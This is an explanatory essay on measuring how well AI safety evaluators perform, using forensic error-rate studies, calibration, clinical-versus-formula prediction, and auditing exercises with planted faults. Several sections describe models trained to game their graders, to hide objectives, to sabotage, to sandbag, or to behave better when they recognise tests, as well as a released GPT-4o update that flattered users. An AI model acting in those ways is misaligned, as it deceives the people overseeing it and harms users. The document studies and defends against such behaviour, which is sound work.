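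*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* reports a fairer test on the same collection of studies. The test leaves out each calibration question in turn, sets the weights from the others, and uses a logarithmic score. A newer method beat a plain average on most questions and also beat Cooke's weights, though less clearly. This is indirect evidence, but it suggests that Cooke's weights improve on a plain average for questions that weren't used to set them.

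*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that other studies have found a plain average does about as well as weighting, or only slightly worse. It also cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that ten calibration questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgments. Related questions, like related forecasts, provide less evidence than independent ones, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

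A safety team with ten or twenty calibration questions should therefore probably use a plain average. The test is still worth running because it can identify a badly calibrated expert like Yusuf. A perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as he did only about once in 7,000 tries.

### How often forensic examiners are wrong

Forensic examiners make a judgment closer to a safety evaluator's when they decide whether a suspect left a fingerprint. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* explains that they rely on expertise rather than a numerical standard. For a long time nobody systematically measured how often they were wrong. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* reports that some people claimed an experienced examiner who used the method properly had a "zero error rate".

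In 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 fingerprint examiners pairs of prints whose true sources were known to the researchers. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people 0.1% of the time and wrongly ruled out a true match 7.5% of the time. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* describes a later test with palm marks, in which 226 examiners made the same two errors at rates of 0.7% and 9.5%. Examiners seem to accept more missed matches to avoid false accusations. A safety evaluator makes a similar trade-off, and a test like this would show her how many dangerous models she misses for each harmless one she wrongly flags.

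An evaluator can't assume that her profession's average error rate is her own, because error rates can differ greatly between members. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 volunteer examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. They reported a false match in fewer than 1% of the comparisons where there was no true match, but a small number of examiners made most of the errors.

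Error rates also depend on how researchers count inconclusive answers. In a study of handwriting, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different people and wrongly said 114 times (3.1%) that one person had written both. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) objects that the total includes inconclusive answers, which can't be wrong, and gets 3.6% without them. An AI safety evaluator could likewise lower her error rate by calling every hard case inconclusive. Asking for probabilities removes this incentive, because under the Brier score an answer of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25 whatever the truth is.

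Many examiners seem to know little about the error rates in their own field. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey in which 183 forensic examiners estimated how often people in their field make mistakes. Some said a false match was impossible, while others put the rate as high as 50% for work such as comparing fingerprints. When asked for a source, 79% couldn't name one. The examiners did correctly expect false matches to be rarer than missed ones.

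### Tests that examiners don't see coming

Accredited forensic laboratories have to test their staff regularly, but the staff usually know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* gives several reasons why such tests may make examiners look more accurate than they are. The samples arrive with different packaging and paperwork from those in real cases, the tests are often too easy, and some examiners behave differently during a test. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended blind tests, which examiners can't tell from real cases.

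The Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind tests in fingerprints, firearms, drugs and several other fields. Staff studied how evidence normally arrives in each department, then made up cases and submitted them the same way (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Because the programme tests the whole laboratory, it can catch a mislabelled sample as well as a bad comparison.

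Safety evaluators worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, and they should have the same worry about themselves. An evaluator who knows that a colleague has planted a fault will search longer than she would during routine work with a release due the next day. In the AI exercises described below, the human evaluators knew they were taking part in an exercise.

A company that reviews several internal versions of each model could run blind tests of its evaluators. The evaluators would consent in general to surprise tests, and someone outside the team would occasionally include a version with a planted fault. That person would have to reveal the test before anyone acted on the result and make sure that nobody used the faulty version.

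### Four teams and one planted purpose

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at Anthropic. One group trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from the software that grades models during training, even when users would be worse off. For instance, the model believed that this software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective.

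| Team | Access | Hours worked on the case | Total person-hours | Found the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but without a tool for finding concepts inside the model | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

Team 4 was made up of researchers from outside Anthropic and had access similar to what outside evaluators often get. It spent more than twice as much time as any other team, though the successful teams' hours include only the time until their key discovery, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours that the purpose produced. Marks and colleagues are confident that the task was possible with conversation alone, so a different team might have succeeded. But an outside evaluator who finds nothing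 through conversation should be much less reassured than a company that finds nothing after searching the training data too.

The success of three out of four teams is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team. One member, working in New York, found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the members in California were awake. The organisers then split off everyone who had seen the answer and let the rest continue. Under the original plan, the result would have been two out of three.

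All four teams also studied the same model, so the exercise shows little about how they would do on another. It didn't measure their calibration either, because the organisers graded explanations rather than probabilities.

### What innocent models add

Anthropic's 2025 exercise had no control model without a hidden purpose. A team that suspected every model would therefore always have been right that something was wrong, though it would still have had to work out what. Some teams pursued false leads. Two spent time on the model's assumption that the year was 2025, and others looked for coded messages in the odd facts it often added. With a control model, the organisers could have learned how often such oddities lead a team to conclude wrongly that a model has a hidden purpose.

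AI auditors can report hidden quirks in models that have none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on answers from a model that nobody had tampered with. The auditor correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk in only 8% to 53% of attempts, depending on the instructions the model had received. When it was wrong, it typically accused the model of trying to keep users engaged, a charge vague enough to fit almost any chatbot.

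*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic exercise that did include decoys. Samuel Bowman, who also judges models in the company's real audits, had two hours to assess five models, three of them saboteurs and two innocent, using an automated auditing tool. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

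Bowman's Brier score was at most about 0.10, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. It could be much lower, because "less than 50%" might mean 45% or 5%. The exercise also helped separate his contribution from the tool's. The tool's overall report and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, and Bowman found the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself.

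The saboteurs made no special effort to hide, so the result doesn't show that he would catch one that did. The innocent models, which served as decoys, were harder to clear than the models Anthropic sells would have been, because they misbehaved more. A decoy is useful only if an evaluator could plausibly mistake it for a guilty model. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the decoys had behaved as well as Anthropic's products, the misbehaviour scores would have revealed the saboteurs.

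### How many cases it takes

Suppose a team judges 20 guilty and 20 innocent models, and flags 12 of the guilty ones and 3 of the innocent ones. Its detection rate is 60% (95% confidence interval 36% to 81%), and its false-alarm rate is 15% (3% to 38%). Both rates would therefore be very uncertain even with 40 models, which is far more than any of the exercises above gave people.

Estimating calibration takes more cases, because the organisers have to check it separately at each level of confidence. To learn to within 10 percentage points how often a team is right when it says 90%, they need about 35 cases in which it said 90%. For 50%, they need about 96. If the team uses five levels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), the total is about 330, assuming its answers fall at each level as often as the organisers need.

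In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) collected 104 judgments from 25 auditors about whether research projects had been sabotaged. The auditors' average Brier score was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always putting the probability of sabotage at 50%.

Testing an AI auditor takes much less work than testing a person, because the AI can start afresh each time, while a person who has learned the answer can't try the same case again. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted faults, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI auditor investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. But the models share only 14 different faults, so the results reveal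 less about how well the auditor would find other faults than the number of investigations suggests. The auditor could also make ten guesses per investigation with no penalty for wrong ones, and the test included no models without a planted fault.

How confident a team should be in its flags also depends on the share of models that are guilty. In the exercise with 40 models, 12 of the 15 that the team flagged were guilty, so 80% confidence in a flag was justified. Suppose that only one in 100 real models is guilty. With the same error rates, the team would flag about six of the ten guilty models in every 1,000 and about 149 of the 990 innocent ones, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. A team that still put 80% on each flag being correct would be far too confident. Organisers should therefore vary the share of guilty models, tell the team what it is, and check that the team's probabilities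 change accordingly.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The main doubt about all these exercises is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, and there are good reasons to suspect either.

Training a model to have one particular fault tends to change a small, recognisable part of it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to investigate than models whose faults arose more diffusely. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, the training data contained documents that stated what the model believed about its graders. Three teams found these documents, although they made up only one in 10,000. A natural fault might leave no such documents.

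People who plant faults in models also try to make them hard to find, while accidental faults aren't deliberately hidden. Marks and colleagues trained their model to keep its purpose secret, and say this may be unrealistic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a 2025 exercise in which one team couldn't reliably tell which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The paper suggests that deceptive models outside such exercises might be easier to detect.

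The method used to plant faults in a model can greatly change how often an evaluator finds them. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 faults in models in several ways. Averaged over all the tools, the AI auditor identified the fault in 51.3% of its investigations for the method that made faults easiest to find, and in 22.2% for the method that made them hardest to find. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the rate for natural faults, or whether that rate lies between them.

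Planting a fault in a model can also cause unintended damage. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that some published models with planted faults had become worse at ordinary conversation. One auditing tool did better on the models that had stayed closest to normal, so the damage may have made the faults harder for that tool to find.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares a forensic test to checking an instrument. Passing doesn't guarantee that the instrument is accurate in the field, but failing rules out any claim that it is. Failure is this conclusive for AI evaluators only when the planted faults are no harder to find than real ones. Missing an obvious saboteur is a serious problem, but an evaluator may still be good at her job if she misses a fault that experts spent weeks hiding.

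A company could also test evaluators on faults that arose naturally. It could take an old model whose worst fault nobody noticed until after release, remove the model's name, and give it to evaluators who have never worked with it. They would have the same tools as the original team, and the company could check their findings against the fault that real use revealed. Few such models exist, and evaluators may have read about the famous ones, but even five or ten would help show whether evaluators who find planted faults can also find natural ones.

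### When experts agree and nobody knows the answer

Many questions in AI safety have no known answer. For example, evaluators will not build a biological weapon to find out whether a model's advice on making one works. In such cases they often check whether several experts give the same rating. This is a weaker test, because disagreement shows that at least some of the experts are wrong, but agreement doesn't show that they are right. They may all have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks. Experts who discuss their answers first, as in some panels, may agree more without being more accurate.

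*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and used an AI judge to grade them. To check the judge, three experts in chemical and biological safety graded 50 conversations for how well the model resisted a persistent attacker, and 50 answers for how useful they would be to someone planning harm. The experts worked separately and saw neither the judge's scores nor the models' names.

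The experts agreed closely, with agreement of 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm, where 1 is perfect. One expert was stricter, giving an average of 51 out of 100 for resistance when the other two gave 62 and 63. Agreement was still high because scores varied far more between conversations than between experts.

The AI judge ranked the conversations and answers in a fairly similar order to the experts, but its scores were on average 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harm. Compared with the experts, it was therefore too optimistic about whether a model would give in and too pessimistic about how harmful its answers would be if it did. The resistance gap was 17 points for conversations the judge considered safe and 40 points for those it considered unsafe.

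The three experts had relevant training, but their close agreement doesn't show that they were right and the judge was wrong. They shared a profession and a scoring guide, so close agreement would be just as likely if all three were 20 points too harsh on resistance. Four of five other AI judges ranked the resistance conversations in much the same order as the first judge, but that doesn't prove the first judge right either. Jin and colleagues sensibly use their judge only to rank models, not to measure how dangerous any of them is.

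Evaluators could partly check ratings of how useful an answer is by substituting harmless tasks. The experts and the AI judge would rate instructions for ordinary laboratory tasks, and novices would then try to follow them. If the novices usually succeeded with instructions that the experts had all rated nearly useless, the experts' ratings would have been wrong despite their agreement.

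## Combining the evidence by judgment or by formula

After testing a model, a safety team may have a dozen benchmark scores, a red team's report and several experts' ratings. These may support different conclusions, but the team has to reach a single one. Usually its members read everything, discuss it and decide. They could instead agree on a formula beforehand, put the numbers in and accept the result.

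Psychologists call combining evidence by judgment "clinical prediction" and combining it by formula "statistical prediction". Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly for predictions about people, and formulas have usually done at least as well as experts. AI models differ enough from patients and job applicants that safety teams can apply only some of these findings.

### What Meehl compared

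In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a later critic corrected an error in one.

Meehl asked how people should combine evidence, which is a separate question from how they gather it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, illustrate the difference with a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale added up 30 ratings by psychiatric staff, some as subjective as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. It put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct outcome group, out of five. When the staff discussed the patients and made their own predictions, they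 got about 45% right.

A safety team can likewise use a formula to combine subjective evidence, such as a red-teamer's rating from 0 to 4 of how much a model helped. A team that has only automated test scores but weighs them in a meeting is still using clinical prediction.

### How often formulas win

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published the largest comparison, covering 136 studies in which people and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as a diagnosis, a student's success or a parolee's return to crime. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies, about as accurate as people in 64 and clearly less accurate in 8. A clear difference was one at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct.

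In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. Experience and training made little difference to how well the experts did. The eight studies in which experts beat the formula had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl suspect these results came from a mixture of luck and extra information.

Nearly half of the studies found judgment and formulas tied, and Grove and Meehl count those ties in favour of formulas because a formula is usually cheaper. That is a good argument for a clinic with thousands of patients, but an AI company that releases a few major models a year has little reason to care about saving staff time.

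A 2006 meta-analysis of predictions by mental health practitioners drew on 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the 92 comparisons, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage varied with what people were predicting and how much information they had.

In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues combined 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. Formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for predictions by experts who knew the jobs and often had extra information. For students' grades, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. For other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree, they were 0.47 and 0.46, but this near tie depends on one study of 38 students in which the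 faculty predicted unusually well. Without that study, the figures would be roughly 0.47 and 0.38.

Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that people who select staff and students still rarely use formulas. One reason may be that experts tend to stay confident in their judgment even when it works badly.

A formula can predict better than experts and still predict poorly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which interviewers' ratings of prisoners had almost no relation to what the prisoners did in the year after release, with a highest correlation of 0.06. A formula based on three facts about each prisoner's record reached 0.22, which still leaves most of the differences in prisoners' behavior unexplained. Similarly, a formula that identifies dangerous AI models more accurately than a safety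 team could still miss many of them.

### Why doctors do better

Doctors have done better against formulas than psychologists have. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 46 comparisons between doctors' judgment and diagnostic rules, covering 13 medical conditions. The review counted missed diagnoses separately from false alarms, which most earlier reviews hadn't done.

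Rules and doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses in 36 comparisons, and the rules raised fewer false alarms in nine of those. The rules missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons. They missed fewer in only two, and raised more false alarms in both.

Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences between methods come from where each one sets its threshold. A rule that classifies more people as ill will miss fewer diagnoses but wrongly flag more healthy people, even if it is no better at telling ill people from healthy ones. Similarly, a new rule for AI releases might catch more dangerous models only because it holds back more models overall. To find out whether the rule is better than a team's judgment, a company should compare the two when both hold back the same number of models.

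Doctors may also do well because they see the patient. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which a specialist who had examined intensive care patients made better predictions than a scoring system. A later version of the system was better than such judgments at predicting which patients would leave hospital alive. An expert's advantage may therefore last only until someone adds what the expert noticed to the formula.

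It is harder to say whether patients benefit when doctors use these rules. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care provided*, collected 27 randomised trials comparing diagnosis with and without a rule. They judged most to have a high or uncertain risk of bias in at least three of six respects.

### Consistency and equal weights

A formula always gives the same answer for the same evidence. A person may weigh the same test score differently from one day to the next, and this variation mostly adds error.

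In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He describes a study in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then incurable. The doctors rated several features of each sample, and then the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but their ratings of the separate features did predict survival once a formula combined them.

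Researchers can also build a formula that copies an expert's judgment. They work out how much weight the expert usually gives to each piece of evidence, then apply those weights to every case. The formula usually predicts better than the expert. This method might appeal to a safety team because it requires a record of past judgments but no record of what the models went on to do.

Dawes found, however, that the experts' weights had no particular advantage. The table shows the correlations between several kinds of prediction and the outcome in four of his examples.

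| Task | Experts | Copy of the experts | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling neurosis from psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

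Dawes chose the sizes of the weights at random but made sure that each piece of evidence pushed the prediction in the right direction. These random weights matched or beat the copies of the experts in three of the four tasks, and equal weights did better still.

Fitted weights are the ones that best match past outcomes. They did clearly better than equal weights on the first task, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores for each, or 78 patients per score. Equal weights did slightly better at predicting grades, where there were 90 students and ten facts about each, or nine students per fact. Dawes says fitted weights need about 15 to 20 cases per piece of evidence to beat equal weights. With fewer cases, fitted weights reflect too many chance patterns in the sample.

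Equal weights work well partly because moderate changes in the weights don't change the ranking much. Suppose one formula counts the first of two unrelated scores double, and another counts the second double. Their results still have a correlation of 0.80.

### Four models and three tests

Suppose a company will use four new models, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, as coding agents. It can closely supervise only two, so it wants to know which are most likely to cause a serious security incident. Each model has taken three tests, and a higher score is worse on all three.

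The company can't simply add up the raw numbers, because the tests use different scales. It first standardises each score by comparing it with the scores of earlier models:

Standardised score = (score − average of earlier models) ÷ standard deviation of earlier models

The standard deviation measures how widely the earlier models' scores were spread. On average, those models got round a security barrier in 4% of staged tasks (standard deviation 2 percentage points), made 30 false reports per 1,000 tasks (standard deviation 10) and solved 50% of a set of hacking tasks (standard deviation 20 percentage points). The table gives the standardised scores in brackets.

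| Model | Got round a barrier | False reports per 1,000 tasks | Hacking tasks solved | Total | Rank by total | Greta's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8% (+2.0) | 25 (−0.5) | 40% (−0.5) | +1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Birch | 5% (+0.5) | 40 (+1.0) | 80% (+1.5) | +3.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cedar | 3% (−0.5) | 30 (0.0) | 60% (+0.5) | 0.0 | 3 | 4 |
| Elm | 2% (−1.0) | 15 (−1.5) | 90% (+2.0) | −0.5 | 4 | 2 |

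Adding the raw numbers would have made Alder look the safest of the four, because percentages on the barrier test are small and hardly affect the total.

Greta, an experienced evaluator, reads the same results and ranks the models by judgment. Alder worries her most because it got around barriers twice as often as the average earlier model. She puts Elm second because it solved 90% of the hacking tasks. None of Birch's results stands out, so she puts it third, although all three are worse than average. The company would supervise Alder and Elm if it followed Greta's ranking, and Birch and Alder if it followed the formula.

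No fixed set of positive weights could produce Greta's ranking. Elm ranks above Birch only if the hacking test has more than three times the weight of the barrier test, and those weights also put Elm above Alder. Greta must therefore have given the hacking test more weight when she judged Elm than when she judged the others.

She could still be right. If she believes that hacking ability becomes much more dangerous above some level, she could add that to the formula, but she would have to say where the level is and why Elm's 90% is above it and Birch's 80% isn't. The company would learn whether she was right only by watching what happened, and four models would be far too few to settle it.

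The formula's ranking is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the company weights the tests. Birch stays first if the company doubles the weight of any one test, but doubling the weight of the hacking test moves Elm from last place to second. The company can check the effect of such changes in a few minutes before it relies on the ranking.

Adding up scores also lets a good result cancel out a bad one. That is acceptable when a company decides which models to supervise, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon shouldn't pass just because it rarely lies about its work. For dangers like that, a company needs a separate limit that no other score can offset.

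### What carries over to AI releases

A company with three tests would need about 45 to 60 past models with known outcomes before weights fitted to those outcomes were likely to predict better than equal weights. If serious incidents are rare, even 60 models might include only one or two that had one. More conversations per model don't help much, because a million conversations with one model show only how that model's test scores relate to its behaviour. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates from simulated conversations covered only four models.

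Having so few models to learn from rules out most fitted formulas, but it is also a reason to distrust experts, who have to learn from the same models. Experts do know things about how AI systems work that aren't in the outcome data. An equal-weight formula can use much of that knowledge, because someone still has to choose the tests and decide which results are bad signs.

Many evaluators would say that each new model is unique, so averages from earlier models don't apply. Grove and Meehl answer a similar objection about patients. If a surgeon recommends an operation, you want to know how often it works and how many people die from it, and you wouldn't be satisfied to hear that you are unique. The difficulty is choosing which earlier cases are comparable, but an expert who draws on her experience has to make that choice too.

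Rapid change is a more serious problem. Kuncel and colleagues discuss the worry that hiring formulas go out of date as jobs change. They reply that a formula with outdated weights still works fairly well unless a good sign turns into a bad one, which nobody has observed in hiring research. It could easily happen in AI testing. A low rate of misbehaviour is normally reassuring, but a model that recognises tests might have an unusually low rate because it is hiding misbehaviour. Under the formula, that low rate would still count in the model's favour. An evaluator who noticed the problem could drop or replace that test. If she didn't notice, her own judgment would be wrong in the same way.

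Developers can also game a fixed formula. If a model's release depends on three tests, a company may train its models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Judgment is harder to game, but a team under pressure to release a model can find reasons to discount a single bad result. Unless someone specified beforehand how much that result would count, nobody can show that the team changed its standards.

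The hardest case is a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no outcomes to measure. Dawes recommends equal weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know whether each piece of evidence counts for or against it. His example is the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police in the 1970s. Two opposing sides had argued for particular bullets, each with support from ballistics experts. Two researchers instead asked the policymakers what mattered to them, which was stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three criteria, and the researchers weighted the ratings equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people and less likely to injure them than the one the police were using, and the city adopted it.

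A company could divide its release decisions the same way. Its leaders would decide which harms matter and how much, and its evaluators would rate the model on each. But the Denver example shows only that this method can produce a decision that people accept. No one yet knows whether equal weights predict AI catastrophes better than experts do.

Companies already use fixed thresholds for some dangers, but a threshold makes a decision mechanical only if the company decides in advance what it will do when a model crosses it. When Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's thresholds on two virology tasks, the company weighed those scores against other evidence. It could instead have a rule that passing both thresholds always triggers certain safeguards, which would give evaluators more time for the cases that no rule covers.

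### A broken leg

Sometimes a person should overrule the formula. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor recently broke his leg and can't move because he is in a hip cast. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, but it would be absurd to stick to the 84%.

Grove and Meehl point out that this case is clear because anyone can see that the professor's leg is in a cast, and everyone knows how a cast affects a person's plans. Experts who overrule a formula usually rely on a less certain fact and a much less certain inference from it.

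In AI testing, a "broken leg", meaning a fact that justifies overriding the formula, might be a log showing that the model's tools were switched off during the hacking test. A colleague can check the log, and a low score is obviously uninformative if the model couldn't use its tools. A colleague can't check an evaluator's feeling that a model is "too polite to be honest", and it isn't obvious how that feeling should change the result.

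Grove and Meehl also argue that most overrides don't improve predictions. Suppose an expert and a formula each make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. They are right equally often about those 80, so the other 20 determine which does better. If the expert is right about 12 of the 20, the formula is right about only eight, and the expert does better overall. But experts rarely do better overall in the studies, so on average they can't be right in most of their disagreements with the formula.

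Grove and Meehl add that many of these disagreements between expert and formula arise because the expert weighed the same facts inconsistently, not because the expert deliberately overrode the formula. Those mistakes could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Grove and Meehl therefore advise experts to set a high bar for overriding a formula, without ruling it out. In 1996 they knew of no study that had looked at this question.

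Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, have since measured the effect of judges overriding an algorithm in a large American city. The judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and the algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. The researchers compared each judge's results with the results expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. They couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated it from similar defendants whom other judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

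On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by tossing a coin when they overrode it. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, and they used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. Their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm lacked, such as details of a defendant's mental health or finances.

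Some safety evaluators may also be able to improve on a formula, but a company has to identify them by checking how their overrides turn out, not by their seniority.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

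According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's tests of a model update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't identify flattery as the problem. The company had no release test for flattery. OpenAI decided to release the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this "the wrong call".

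OpenAI's staff weighed the good numbers against the testers' doubts and reached a conclusion by judgment. They didn't use a formula, so this isn't a case of human intuition beating one. A fixed rule that included the testers' ratings might have stopped the update, depending on how much weight it gave them.

The testers' doubts weren't a broken-leg case either, because a feeling that the tone is wrong is hard for someone else to check, and a change in tone is often harmless. The doubts turned out to be important, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that before the release.

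OpenAI now tests for flattery before a release, and it has promised to block launches when testers' impressions warrant it, even if the numbers look good. The new test is easy to justify because it divides the work between people and formulas the way Dawes thinks it should be divided. People noticed that something was wrong, and a test can now check for it in every later update.

Whether the second change helps depends on how often the testers' doubts are right, and one success can't show that. Suppose that 10 of 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 20 of the 100. Even if the testers have no skill at spotting faults, about two of those 20 updates will be faulty. People will probably remember the two correct doubts and forget the other 18.

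Now suppose the testers have some skill, and the 20 updates they doubt include four of the faulty ones. Blocking all 20 would prevent four bad launches and delay 16 good ones. This would be worthwhile if a bad launch is more than four times as harmful as a needless delay, so a company can reasonably act on doubts that are usually wrong. But it should also look at the 20 updates with the worst test scores. If those include six of the faulty ones, the company would do better to ignore the testers and make its tests stricter.

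OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. To judge how reliable its testers were, the company would need to know how they felt about each update, including those that caused no trouble.

### Keeping a log of overrides

A company can collect this evidence by keeping a log. Before each decision, it would write down the rule's answer and the expert's probability that something will go wrong. It would then add the final decision and, if it overrode the rule, the reason. Later, someone who didn't take part in the decision would record what happened. The log has to include cases where the expert and the rule agreed, and doubts that the company ignored.

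The expert should write down her probability before she sees the rule's answer. Otherwise nobody can tell from the log how well she does without the rule's help. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* recommends a similar comparison in medicine, with doctors and the rule assessing the same patients. Some researchers want this done before anyone adopts the rule, because a rule that adds nothing to doctors' judgment isn't worth using.

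A company could also show experts the rule's answer and let them change it. Dawes and colleagues report that people who were allowed to do this made worse predictions than the rule alone, though researchers had tested it in only a few settings. In one experiment, people guessed which of several baseball players had won an award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player from the highest-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they followed the rule less often.

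The log will have gaps if the company never releases the models that its expert wants to hold back. The company could let volunteers try minor updates whose worst likely effect is annoyance, even if the expert objects. OpenAI already plans to let some users test certain updates early. Suppose that volunteers try 20 updates that the expert wanted to hold back, and eight turn out to have serious faults. They also try 20 updates with similar test scores that didn't worry her, and three have serious faults. This suggests that she notices something the tests miss, although a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six by chance. For a model that might be dangerous, the company would have to rely on further tests under close supervision.

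It may take years to collect enough disagreements between the expert and the rule. If the expert is right in 80% of them, about 20 are enough for a good chance of showing that she beats the rule. If she is right in only 60%, it takes about 200. Major releases alone won't provide that many, so the company should also log smaller decisions, such as changes to safeguards or new uses of a model inside the company. Skill at those decisions may not carry over to the biggest ones, but an expert whose overrides usually make small decisions worse shouldn't be free to override the rule on large ones.

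If the expert's overrides do better than the rule, the company should ask what she noticed and try to turn it into a test. If they do worse, it can restrict them, for instance by allowing an override only when a second person can check the fact behind it and agrees that this fact makes the rule's answer wrong.

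## Judging a published risk assessment that rests on opinion

A company can check its own experts by keeping a log of their decisions, but outsiders never see that log. They see a published conclusion, such as "the risk is very low", and a summary of the evidence. If that evidence is mostly expert opinion, outsiders can't rerun it as they could a benchmark, but they can ask whom the company consulted, what it asked, and what it did with the answers.

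METR asked these questions about one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* from February 2026 and published its findings in May. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the evidence didn't support it.

### How sixteen opinions became "very low"

The section is about AI that can do research and development without people. Very fast automated research could upset the balance of power between countries. If the AI also had dangerous aims, people might lose control of it. Anthropic judged the risk of such a catastrophe "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

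The argument is that the risk from other fields is also low, because Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research, the field where Anthropic expects to notice such an ability first.

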